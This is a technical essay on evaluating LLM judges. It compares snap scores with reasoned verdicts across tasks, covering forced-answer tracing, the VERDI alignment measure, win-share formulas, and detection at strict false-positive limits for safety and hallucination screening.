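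Chance could also explain the disagreement. A judge might pick its verdict at random in its opening words, with the same probabilities as its snap score, and then write reasoning to support it. The reasoning would have no effect on the verdict, yet with a snap score of 0.70 for A, the verdict would be B in 30% of runs. With a snap score of 0.98, it would be B in only 2%. A single disagreement is therefore much stronger evidence that the reasoning mattered when the snap score was extreme, unless the judge's snap scores are always extreme.

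When the snap score is moderate, resampling helps test whether the random rationalizer explains the conflict. If the judge writes ten fresh rationales at a temperature above zero and at least nine end in B, the random rationalizer is a poor explanation, because with a 30% chance of B it would produce that result in only about one in 7,000 sets of ten. If three or four end in B, the random rationalizer is enough to explain the conflict.

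Even when the verdict changes consistently, the written argument may not be the cause. A judge that reasons has more opportunities to react to irrelevant material, because it may restate a label or quote at length from the longer response before it concludes. To test a label's effect, the evaluator can swap it between the responses, or remove it, and generate new rationales. If the judge argues for B only when B has the label "expert", the label is responsible, even if the rationale is about clarity. The evaluator should also rerun the unaltered prompt the same number of times, since some verdicts will change even when the prompt doesn't.

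Even if the conflict survives all of this, it shows only that the verdict changed, and the new one may be worse. The planted mistakes in Cox and colleagues' experiment changed correct answers to wrong ones, and a model's own reasoning can do the same. On the anachronism task, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 77.6% without reasoning to 67.2% with it. By the earlier formula for accuracy differences, the two sets of answers must have differed on at least 10.4% of cases, and the reasoned answer was wrong in most of them. For Gemma 2 9B on logical deduction, reasoning raised accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The argument from disagreement applies equally to both models, so an evaluator can't use it to decide which of them to trust.

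A judge might work through a comparison properly and confirm its snap score, so agreement between the score and the verdict does not prove that the written reasoning was a rationalization.

### Following the verdict through the rationale

An evaluator can find out where a verdict changed by cutting the rationale at several points and asking for the answer at each. This is the forced answering that Boppana and colleagues used, and Weng and Huang took similar readings from partial rationales. Suppose two rationales both end in B, and the evaluator finds these probabilities for B along the way:

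| Share of the rationale the judge has written | First rationale | Second rationale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One quarter | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Half | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Three quarters | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| All | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the first rationale, the verdict changed within the opening sentences. If those sentences only announce that B is stronger, the remaining three quarters probably defend a choice the judge had already made. In the second rationale, the verdict changed between the halfway and three-quarter points. The evaluator can read that passage and might find, say, that the judge recalculated a total and found an error in response A. Checking that one claim is much quicker than checking the whole rationale, and if the claim is false, the evaluator has good reason to reject the reasoned verdict.

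The work by Han and colleagues suggests that it is safer to cut the judge's text at the end of a paragraph, because a reading taken just before the judge names a response may partly reflect the name it is about to write. In the smaller models that Boppana and colleagues tested, forced answers lagged behind the probe, perhaps because the models were not used to being interrupted. An uncertain reading early in a small judge's text therefore doesn't prove that the judge had no preference.

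This test can't reveal considerations missing from the written reasoning. An evaluator could look for those by asking a separate question in a fresh conversation, as in *Cherry-pick Override*.

### Checking the steps against the conclusion

The remaining test needs only the finished text, so it works with hosted judges that expose no probabilities. The evaluator checks whether the steps of the rationale support its conclusion. Qi and colleagues automated this in VERDI, a method for judges that compare claims with a source document and then answer yes or no. Its central measure is step-verdict alignment:

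SVA = steps that support the verdict / steps that reach a conclusion of their own

In one example, a judge checks three claims about a job applicant against a résumé. It verifies two, finds no evidence for the third and answers NO, because under the rules one invented claim is enough to fail. Only one of the three steps supports NO, so the formula gives an alignment of 1/3, although the published figure is 2/3. The measure's weakness here is counting every step equally. It gives a correct verdict a low score, even though a single decisive error can rightly outweigh any number of correct claims.

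VERDI combines alignment with several other features. One is the share of claims on the majority side, and another is the share of the judge's quotations that really appear in the source. It also counts words, hedges, negations and quoted passages. A logistic regression trained on labelled verdicts turns these into a confidence score. On three public benchmarks for checking summaries, general facts and scientific claims, its AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones was as follows:

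| Judge | Signal | SummEval | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | VERDI | 0.717 | 0.737 | 0.910 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Token probability | 0.371 | 0.523 | 0.511 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | VERDI | 0.755 | 0.662 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | VERDI | 0.681 | 0.699 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Token probability | 0.373 | 0.494 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-9B | VERDI | 0.654 | 0.648 | not reported |
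| Qwen3.5-9B | Token probability | 0.417 | 0.421 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-27B | VERDI | 0.637 | 0.560 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Token probability | 0.325 | 0.479 | not reported |

VERDI's advantage over token probabilities isn't evidence about snap scores, because these are the post-reasoning probabilities described earlier. For GPT-4.1-mini, they were almost always above 0.999. The comparison also favors VERDI because its regression learned the direction of each feature from labels, while the token probabilities were used without that adjustment. For Qwen3.5-27B on SummEval, the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.325. Reversing their ranking would raise it to 0.675, above VERDI's 0.637. VERDI would still be ahead in the other comparisons after such a reversal.

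Qi and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1-mini on a company's own rubrics for text about jobs and applicants. Here the token probabilities were far more useful, and VERDI did not always win:

| What the judge checks | Token probability | Stated confidence | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the text makes any claims about the applicant | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Whether those claims are accurate | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
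| Whether job details are accurate | 0.706 | not reported | 0.915 |
| Whether the skills mentioned are relevant | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Whether the text is logically plausible | 0.905 | not reported | 0.905 |
| Grammar | 0.995 | not reported | 1.000 |
| Whether the text overpromises | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

VERDI did best where the judge had to compare specific statements with a document, a task that leaves a clear series of steps to examine. Token probability did better on the simplest check, but that result depends on about six errors, because the judge was right on 98.7% of those cases. Stated confidence did best on overpromising, where VERDI was worse than chance. Judging overpromising depends more on tone than on separate facts, and the rationales contain fewer distinct steps.

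It is unclear how much of VERDI's success comes from checking the logic. On FEVER, the number of negations alone had an AUROC of 0.718, close to the full method's 0.737, while alignment alone reached 0.529. On the company's rubrics, the surface features alone scored 0.843, slightly above the 0.832 for all features together. Word counts may work because a judge writes differently when a case is difficult, but Qi and colleagues found that surface features did not transfer between datasets. An evaluator who uses VERDI on a new task will probably need to retrain it.

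Alignment is most useful as a warning: when it is low, the verdict may be wrong. When the judge checked whether claims about applicants were accurate, average alignment was 0.925 for right verdicts and 0.685 for wrong ones. If most steps in a rationale favor A but its verdict is B, the rationale gives little reason to prefer B over the snap verdict, unless one step is decisive. VERDI doesn't cover comparisons between two responses, so an evaluator would have to classify the steps by which response they favor and retest the measure.

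High alignment is much less informative. On FEVER, 59% of the judge's errors had an alignment of at least 0.8, often because the judge had misread the evidence and then reasoned consistently from the misreading. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, found the same problem when human annotators read judges' rationales for wrong verdicts and tried to infer which verdict each one supported. They recovered the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%.

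## Tasks on which reasoning helps the judge and tasks on which it hurts

When a judge's reasoned verdict contradicts its snap score, the kind of task gives the evaluator a quick first estimate of how often the reasoned verdict will be right, without the slow work of checking rationales one at a time. That rate varies widely, even for one model. When Weng and Huang had Qwen3-VL-32B follow hidden objects through a known series of moves, its reasoned verdict was right in every conflict. When they had it check whether something had happened in ordinary video, reasoning corrected 12 wrong verdicts but overturned 54 right ones.

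The earlier formula for the win share, q, needs the disagreement rate, which many studies don't report. If there are two possible verdicts, the error rates alone still limit q. Let e₁ be the share of cases that the snap verdict gets wrong, e₂ the share that the reasoned verdict gets wrong, and c the share that both get wrong. The reasoned verdict wins wherever only the snap verdict is wrong, so

q = (e₁ − c) / (e₁ + e₂ − 2c).

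If the two verdicts never make the same mistake, c is zero and q is e₁ / (e₁ + e₂). Shared mistakes move q further from 0.50, so this fraction is the lowest q can be when the reasoned verdict is more accurate than the snap verdict, and the highest it can be when the reasoned verdict is less accurate. If the snap verdict is wrong on 20% of cases and the reasoned verdict on 10%, q is at least 0.67. If both are wrong together on 5% of cases, q is 0.75.

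### Judgments that require working something out

Reasoning helps most when the judge has to derive an answer before it can compare the responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, with their built-in thinking on and off. The prompt stayed the same, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. The study also counts how often only one of the two modes was right, in a breakdown that fits the 4-billion-parameter judge. This gives the win share directly:

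| RewardBench category | Only thinking right | Only non-thinking right | Disagreement rate | Thinking's win share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.7% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 59% |
| Safety | 6.2% | 2.7% | 8.9% | 69% |
| Chat Hard | 22.5% | 4.0% | 26.5% | 85% |
| Reasoning | 16.6% | 1.7% | 18.3% | 91% |

The Reasoning category consists of mathematics and code. Chat Hard includes many pairs in which one response reads well but contains errors or answers a slightly different question. In both categories the judge must check something it can't see at a glance. In ordinary Chat the two modes rarely disagreed, and thinking was right in only 59% of the conflicts. Both modes sampled their text at random, so some of those conflicts may be due to chance. The Reasoning figures are a little uncertain because the breakdown implies 81.6% accuracy without thinking, while the main results give 77.1%.

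*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of the same kind, switching reasoning on and off in Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Overall, reasoning raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one, and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. By the formula above, reasoning's win share was at least 57% to 59%, depending on the judge. These minimums are low partly because the averages mix domains where reasoning helped a lot with others where it barely mattered.

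Both studies compared long reasoning with brief writing, not with a snap score. Zhang and colleagues told the non-reasoning judge to begin with a short explanation. In the RewardBench study, the 4-billion-parameter judge used 18% to 30% as much computation to generate its non-thinking replies as to read the prompts, far more than a single letter would need. The studies' win shares are a reasonable starting estimate for conflicts with a snap score, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

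Weng and Huang took a snap score from the probabilities of A and B, before the judge wrote any text. In one test, four open video models were given still frames from a shell game with three cups or from a panel of three switches. Each frame showed an event but not the hidden state that resulted from it. Each model then chose between two step-by-step accounts of what had happened. Both accounts began and ended the same way, so only the events in between could show which was right.

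For each pair of accounts, Weng and Huang made two sets of frames. The first account was right for one set and the second for the other. A judge succeeded only if it chose the right account for both sets, so always giving the same answer would score 0% and guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Success with snap verdicts | Success with reasoned verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5V | 9% | 90% |
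| InternVL3.5-38B | 5% | 70% |
| Molmo2-8B | 2% | 25% |

On single sets of frames, the snap verdicts were right 49% to 53% of the time, because the judges usually gave the same answer to both sets. Qwen's reasoned verdicts were always right, so they differed from its snap verdicts in about half of all cases.

Weng and Huang then looked for the step where the snap verdict fails. When they replaced the frames with a written list of events, success with snap verdicts was still only 10% to 12.5%. When they supplied the resulting states instead, all four judges reached 100%. The judges could compare an account with known states immediately but couldn't work out the states from the events without writing.

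The results from partial rationales fit this explanation. For three of the judges, success stayed below 20% when the researchers read the answer after 64 or fewer tokens of the rationale, and it reached 62% to 84% by 256 tokens. Letting the judges generate an answer of up to eight tokens helped little or not at all. The gain came from the intermediate steps, which took a few hundred tokens to write.

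Qwen's snap scores contained some information about the right answer. Between the two sets of frames, its preference for A over B shifted in the right direction 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging over both orders of the accounts can remove a preference for the first slot, but it can't do a calculation that the judge hasn't done, and it raised the accuracy of Qwen's snap verdicts on single sets to only about 61%.

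The test was artificial, and the frames carried printed labels for the events. When the models had only the position of an arrow to go by, their success rate with reasoning fell to 85% for Qwen, 48% for GLM and 40% for InternVL. These rates were still far above those of the snap verdicts, which reached 4% at most.

A judge must also be able to carry out the steps. Molmo did no better than guessing after it reasoned, and it had much of its trouble updating the states, even when it had the events in writing. With thinking on, the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 52% to 70% on mathematics and code but stayed below 50% on RewardBench's Chat Hard and Safety categories.

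Stronger judges may depend less on written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that less could be gained by choosing the better mode for each case as judges grew, because larger judges were more accurate without reasoning. Their largest Qwen3 judge had 8 billion parameters. None of these comparisons includes the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may need only the first token for some problems that a small judge has to work through. A small Qwen3 judge's 91% win share is therefore weak evidence of how such a model would perform.

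### Checking an answer against a key

Reasoning can lose its advantage in mathematics when the judge is given the correct answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open judges with up to 14 billion parameters. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, then marked the solution correct or incorrect. The test used eight datasets and solutions from two models, for a total of 64,824 judgments per setting.

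In the quick setting, the judge had to answer in one word, with a limit of ten tokens. The software always took the most likely token, so the result is close to a snap verdict, though it doesn't include the token's probability. In the other setting, the judge could reason for up to 8,192 tokens. The comparison covers 13 judges, because three others always reason before answering.

Eight of the 13 judges were more accurate on mathematics when they gave quick verdicts. Where quick verdicts helped, the advantage was 2 to 7 points on individual datasets. On general questions, which covered common sense, ambiguous pronouns and popular misconceptions, eight of the 13 were more accurate with reasoning.

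On the general questions, the largest gain that Laddha and colleagues single out was Qwen3-4B's on WinoGrande, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%, so its reasoned verdict was right in at least 84% of conflicts. Across all eight datasets, Phi-4, the most accurate judge overall, fell from 89.6% with quick verdicts to 87.2% with reasoning, so its reasoned verdict was right in at most 45% of conflicts. The four judges with the best quick verdicts all lost accuracy when they reasoned, while the weakest, Llama-3.2-1B, gained 22 points.

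These mathematics results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, but the two studies gave their judges different tasks. Zhang and colleagues' judges had to work out which response was right. In SLMJURY, the judge had the correct answer and, for the mathematics questions, a worked solution where one was available. The judge then only has to compare two numbers or expressions, so a long derivation adds little and creates more chances for a mistake.

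Other evidence partly supports this explanation. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, giving the non-thinking 4-billion-parameter judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its accuracy on mathematics and code from 77.1% to 85.7%. Thinking without a reference raised it to 96.1%. The gain from the reference was about 45% as large as the gain from thinking, although some of the references may have been wrong. The figure was 41% for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, and the reference didn't help the smallest judge.

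*Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) also found references useful for grading competition mathematics solutions that humans had scored. Asking the judge to compare a student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass was among the three best methods for all five models tested, and the best for three of them.

But access to the answer doesn't fully explain the difference, because the SLMJURY judges also had the reference answer on WinoGrande, where reasoning helped so much. Laddha and colleagues suggest that ten tokens are too few to resolve a pronoun, but a judge that has the reference answer shouldn't need to resolve it. Perhaps the quick verdicts followed the judge's own reading of the sentence instead of the reference answer. The worked solutions may also matter, since only the mathematics datasets included them.

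Two features of the experiment may have favored quick verdicts in mathematics. The first is that the quick prompt told the judge to consider only the final answer, which was also the only thing scored. A judge that reasoned through a solution and rejected it for a faulty step would be marked wrong if the final answer was right. The second is that most of the solutions were correct. The two models that wrote them solved 95% and 82% of the problems in GSM8K, one of the mathematics datasets, so a judge that called every solution correct would be about 89% accurate there. Reasoning could make a judge stricter, so that it caught more of the bad solutions but became less accurate overall because it rejected more of the correct ones.

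Laddha and colleagues did not test their judges without the reference, so the explanation is likely but unproven. An evaluator can test it by running the same judge on the same solutions with and without the reference. If reasoning's win share is much lower with the reference, the judge was using its reasoning to find the answer.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on its form. In *Rethinking LLM Judges*, letting the judge reason freely often made its grades less consistent and had no significant effect on their agreement with human grades. Reasoning within a set structure often improved agreement, especially for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. If free reasoning has a low win share, the prompt may be the cause, so an evaluator could try a structured prompt before giving up on the reasoned verdict.

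### Finding evidence in the material

The shell game frames showed the judges every event, but in ordinary video a judge first has to find the relevant moment. Weng and Huang tested this with 400 clips. One question asks what state some jars are in when a cell phone first appears. The researchers paired the right statement, that the jars are partly hidden, with either a statement that got a detail wrong (the jars are fully visible) or one that denied the phone ever appears.

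| Judge | Wrong detail: snap | Wrong detail: reasoned | Denied event: snap | Denied event: reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5% | 64.1% | 66.6% | 43.1% |
| GLM-4.5V | 59.0% | 63.8% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 54.5% | 60.1% | 86.5% | 63.6% |
| Molmo2-8B | 59.4% | 53.3% | 37.5% | 32.4% |

When the wrong statement contained an incorrect detail, reasoning made no significant difference for any judge. When the statement denied that the event happened, reasoning lowered Qwen's score by 23.5 points and InternVL's by 22.9. The other two judges had smaller losses, which could be due to chance. Based on the error rates, reasoning's win share on the denials was at most 37% for Qwen and 27% for InternVL.

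More reasoning did not solve the problem. GLM lost 19 points on the denials and gained 5.5 on the wrong details with its built-in thinking switched on. On a second set of 400 pairs of clips, reasoning lowered accuracy on denials by 4 to 10 points for all four judges and changed accuracy on details by less than 2.5 points.

Weng and Huang examined Qwen's rationales in a separate run with slightly different settings, where reasoning lowered its accuracy from 61.4% to 43.8%. They counted a video as lost if the snap verdict was right in both orders and the reasoned verdict was wrong in both. This happened with 54 videos, and the reverse happened with 12, so the reasoned verdict was right in 18% of the complete reversals. That figure doesn't cover all conflicts, because another 151 videos had one right and one wrong answer under at least one method.

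Of Qwen's 440 wrong reasoned answers, 396 were that the event never happened. Yet on 36 of the 54 lost videos, Qwen was right in both orders when the wrong option misstated a detail instead of denying the event. Its account of one clip changed with the options it was given. The question referred to the moment when a wooden cabinet "comes back into view". When one option denied that this happened, Qwen's reasoning was that the cabinet had been visible throughout and so could not have come back. When both options assumed the event, Qwen placed it in the very first frame and answered correctly.

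A judge can reject a denial with little difficulty when it has correct information about the events. In the games with cups and switches, reasoning raised accuracy against denials by 7 to 20 points for all four judges. In ordinary video, the difficulty was detecting the event in the first place. When asked directly about a reappearance that was visible in its frames, Qwen confirmed it in 55% of clips with a rationale and 32% with a concise answer. Reasoning helped Qwen detect the event, but it still missed many, and each miss made the denial look correct.

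Some of the apparent losses come from flaws in the test. Among the 83 clips in which something comes back into view, accuracy fell from 73% to 33%, with 23 lost videos and no gains. But in 31 of those clips, the frames supplied to Qwen didn't show the reappearance, so its conclusion was reasonable given those frames. Those clips account for seven of the 23 lost videos. In the 47 clips where the frames clearly showed the reappearance, accuracy still fell from 85% to 42%.

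InternVL's loss is harder to interpret. Even without the video, its snap verdict rejected the denial 75% of the time. It tended to pick the statement that assumed the event, which was always the right one in this test. Reasoning may have lowered its score by weakening a bias that happened to help. Qwen's snap verdict rejected only 8% of denials without the video, so its 67% with the video must have come mostly from the frames.

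For Qwen, however, much of the loss came before any reasoning. Before it had written a word, its accuracy was 48% when the prompt asked for a rationale, compared with 62% when the prompt asked for a concise answer. InternVL's accuracy fell from 80% before its rationale to 61% after it under one fixed prompt, so the loss came from the rationale itself. The ellipsis test described earlier separates these two effects. Rewording the prompt might recover some of Qwen's accuracy, but it wouldn't address an error in InternVL's reasoning.

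How much this matters in practice depends on which mistakes the judge will face. Weng and Huang classified 100 wrong answers from another video model and found that 73 had a wrong detail and only three denied the event. A judge that checks such answers would rarely see denials, the case in which reasoning did worst. When they chose a judge and reading method by performance on denials instead of wrong details, accuracy on wrong details fell by 8.9 points. A win share measured on one kind of mistake can be just as misleading for another.

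### Safety, knowledge and taste

On some tasks, the judge mainly needs a standard to apply. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, thinking improved accuracy on safety comparisons, such as whether a model was right to refuse a request, by 3.5 points for the largest judge and by less than half a point for the other two. With a written rubric and no thinking, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 95.3% for the largest judge and from 71.6% to 84.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, but fell slightly for the smallest. Reasoning doesn't show a judge what a policy allows, so when the two verdicts disagree on a safety comparison, it makes sense to add the policy to the prompt and run both again.

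On knowledge questions, too, longer reasoning seldom gives the judge a fact it doesn't know. These questions make up half of JudgeBench, so they strongly affect any average over it. Zhang and colleagues found that the two modes usually agreed on factual recall and short answers. When conflicts are this rare, reasoning can have a high win share and still raise average accuracy only slightly, as the earlier formula for accuracy differences showed.

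Judge models, at least small Qwen3 ones, can't identify which cases need reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues asked their judges whether they needed to reason about a case, the answer was yes more than 99% of the time, so the team had to train a separate model to choose between a snap score and a reasoned verdict.

The evidence is mixed for ratings of overall quality. Laddha and colleagues compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, which shares its base model but has further training and always reasons. On 80 conversations from MT-Bench, the rank correlation with scores from two much larger models was 0.21 for Phi-4 and 0.57 for the reasoning version. On 1,600 summaries, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.52 for Phi-4 and 0.48 for the reasoning version. The extra training may explain part of either difference. The summaries are the better guide for an evaluator who wants to predict human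 ratings, because people scored them.

Reasoning may also make a judge's preferences more stable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measured, without human labels, how often a judge's preference between two responses changed when they swapped places. The preferences of gpt-oss-120b became more stable as its reasoning effort rose from low to high, though the researchers call the benefit minor. A judge with stable preferences can still be wrong, but across the 13 judges tested, those with less stable preferences also tended to make more errors on labelled comparisons.

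On close calls, the labels themselves limit what an evaluator can learn. The same study had graduate-level annotators compare responses of similar quality, with different people seeing each order. Their preferences conflicted on 33% of pairs. Random errors in the labels pull a measured win share towards 50%. If the true figure is 0.80 and a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, the evaluator will measure

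0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68.

A lower win share on matters of taste than on mathematics may therefore partly reflect disagreement among people.

### How reasoning can make a verdict worse

Researchers' explanations for these losses differ widely in how much evidence supports them. One is that judges bring in irrelevant criteria when they write at length. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The non-reasoning judge chose the better response. The reasoning judge chose the other one, faulting the better response for saying that the assessment should focus on the dominant arm and for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz tuning fork is better than a 256 Hz one. This is a single example, and they don't estimate how common such errors are.

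Weng and Huang's rationales offer more systematic support. In 23 of Qwen's 440 wrong answers, the judge accepted that the event had happened but objected to a minor detail in the right statement and, by elimination, chose a much worse statement that denied the event. In another group of 132 rationales, where the judge concluded that the event never happened, it had first located the event in a particular frame in 31.

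Fixing the criteria in advance also provides indirect evidence that stray criteria cause errors. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, having the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair of answers reduced order-dependent verdicts by 16%. The benefits of safety rubrics and structured mathematics grading also support this explanation. None of these results proves it, but a fixed rubric is easy to try. If the reasoned verdict changes once the judge has one, the first rationale probably depended on criteria that the evaluator doesn't care about.

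Wang and colleagues observed that judges' scores lose fine gradations when the judges reason first. This explanation has better support but explains less. The loss can make a weighted mean less accurate, but it can't explain why a judge switches from A to B, because raising the probability of A from 0.55 to 0.99 leaves the verdict unchanged, so an evaluator who records only which response won can ignore it.

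The third explanation is that plausible text persuades the judge. Reasoning seems to offer some protection when that text comes from the responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested this by having a model lengthen the worse response in pairs with checkable answers. The largest judge's consistency was 74% without thinking and 83% with it.

Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which reasoning helped the judge. The problem was to count the factors of 7 in the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor, for a total of eight. The non-reasoning judge preferred a response that had miscounted the contribution of 49, because its explanation was more detailed. The reasoning judge did the calculation and chose the other response.

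Text from other judges may be more harmful. Laddha and colleagues had three judges criticize one another's verdicts and revise their own over several rounds. Their best debate, among copies of Qwen3-4B, was 87.0% accurate, compared with 87.8% for one copy reasoning alone. A team of different models did 3.3 points worse than its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident wrong verdict can lead a judge to abandon a correct one.

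*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also found that debate made Qwen3-4B's preferences much less stable but made those of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge more stable on close comparisons. Persuasion could explain lower accuracy after a debate, but the lower accuracy doesn't show that persuasion was the cause.

Reasoning can also make a judge more or less sensitive to instructions. When Laddha and colleagues told Phi-4-mini to be strict, its accuracy fell by 12 points with reasoning and by just over 1 point with quick verdicts. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to be lenient, its accuracy fell by about 2 points with reasoning and by 10 with quick verdicts. Across six such instructions, reasoning widened the gap between the best and worst results for three of the five judges tested and narrowed it for the other two.

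A judge's own rationale could persuade it too. InternVL's fall from 80% to 61% under a fixed prompt shows that writing a rationale can lead a judge to the wrong verdict, and the mistakes that Cox and colleagues planted in their experiment had a similar effect. But InternVL may have misread the frames. None of these experiments isolated persuasion, which would require varying how convincing a rationale sounds while keeping its facts and conclusion the same.

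## How the purpose of the score changes the choice

A win share counts right and wrong verdicts, which suits an evaluator who records one verdict per case and considers every mistake equally bad. Many people instead use the score behind the verdict to set a cutoff for blocking harmful replies, send the lowest-scoring answers to a human reviewer, pick the best of several responses, or reward a model during training. The signal that gives more accurate verdicts can be the worse choice for these uses.

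### Detection under a limit on false alarms

Suppose a judge screens 1,000 chatbot replies, 100 of them harmful. Its true positive rate, or recall, is the share of harmful replies it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless replies it flags. Raising the cutoff for flagging a reply lowers both rates. Suppose the operator will accept false alarms on at most 1% of harmless replies, which is nine replies here. That limit is a fixed operating point, and the better signal is the one that catches more harmful replies at that limit.

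| | Post-reasoning probability | Snap score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged at a cutoff of 0.50 | 85 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Harmless replies flagged at a cutoff of 0.50 | 45 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Harmful replies flagged with nine false alarms | 17 | 50 |

In this invented case, the judge flags 130 replies after reasoning and gives them all a probability of 0.99, so no cutoff can separate the 85 harmful ones from the 45 harmless ones. To get down to nine false alarms, the operator would have to keep a random fifth of the flags, which would catch about 17 harmful replies. The snap scores are less accurate at a cutoff of 0.50 but more spread out, so a higher cutoff removes most of the false alarms and still catches 50 harmful replies.

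In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real judges. They studied safety detection, in which the judge labels a prompt or reply as safe or unsafe, and hallucination detection, in which it decides whether a source text supports an answer. With reasoning off, they prefilled the judge's reply up to the label and computed a snap score from the probabilities of the two labels. With reasoning on, they used the label probability after the reasoning instead.

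These are the results for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on hallucinations. They are averages over six datasets, weighted by size:

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.8% | 81.4% |
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.889 |
| Hallucinations caught at a 1% false positive rate | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| At 3% | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| At 5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |
| At 15% | 84.8% | 77.4% |

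Reasoning was better on every measure except the strictest false positive limit, where its detection rate was 12.6 percentage points lower. Across nine models tested on safety and ten on hallucinations, reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 cases but lowered detection at a 1% false positive rate in all 19. Detection fell most for a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on safety data. Reasoning raised that model's accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but reduced the share of unsafe texts it caught at the 1% limit from 40.0% to 13.8%.

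The safety result is firmer than the hallucination result. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B caught more unsafe texts on all nine safety datasets. On hallucinations, one dataset, HaluEval, carries about two-thirds of the weight in the average. If the six datasets counted equally, QwQ-32B would catch 28.8% with reasoning and 29.7% without. On CovidQA, reasoning was far better, at 70.6% against 26.6%, because the judge wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the sound answers there even at the ordinary cutoff, so there were few false alarms to remove. When Chegini and colleagues published the work at a conference in March 2026, they changed "can hurt" in the subtitle to "hurts", but the earlier wording fits the hallucination data better.

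Their explanation is that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1, whether the verdict is right or wrong. During one rationale about a harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average across all false alarms also rose steadily, but some rise was inevitable because these were cases where the reasoning ended in "unsafe". The overall distribution of scores is better evidence. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned safety judge's scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without it, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the judge's mistakes had less extreme scores.

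Reasoning can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Without reasoning, the ordinary Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. With reasoning, it corrected 705 of those errors and wrongly flagged 63 new texts, so the reasoned verdict was right in 92% of the disagreements on safe texts. Yet accuracy over all texts was 2.3 points lower with reasoning, so the reasoned verdict must have been wrong in most of the disagreements on unsafe texts. If one kind of error matters more than the other, the evaluator should calculate how often the reasoned verdict is right in disagreements separately for safe and unsafe texts.

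### Stated scores and combined scores at a strict cutoff

Stated confidence looked like the better first choice for judging how reliable a verdict is. Under a tight limit on false alarms, it does badly. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100 on the safety datasets, then compared that figure with the token probability under the same prompt:

| Unsafe texts caught at a 1% false positive rate | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
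|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, stated confidence caught no unsafe texts on five of the nine datasets, probably because a judge outputs only a few different numbers. If it gives its highest confidence of "unsafe" to 3% of the safe texts, the only cutoff that keeps the false positive rate within 1% is one that flags nothing. Stated confidence and token probability otherwise ranked texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. With reasoning on, token probability lost most of its advantage, and stated confidence did better on three of the nine datasets.

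The researchers also averaged the scores from the two modes with equal weight. On CovidQA, the average caught 79.2% of hallucinations at the 1% limit, more than either mode alone. On safety, it had the best accuracy for three of the five ordinary language models and the best detection rate at the 1% limit for three, and was otherwise within about three points of the best. Averaging requires full reasoning plus one extra pass.

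When the post-reasoning probability is extreme, however, averaging it with the snap score nearly always gives the same verdict as the reasoning alone. If the snap score for A is 0.70 and the post-reasoning probability for A is 0.01, the average is 0.355 and the verdict is B. The snap score would have to exceed 0.99 to change that. The snap score then mainly helps to rank cases that share a verdict.

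A simpler fix is to tell the judge to answer "unsafe" only if it is, for example, 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, this raised QwQ-32B's detection rate with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. Judges without reasoning still generally did better.

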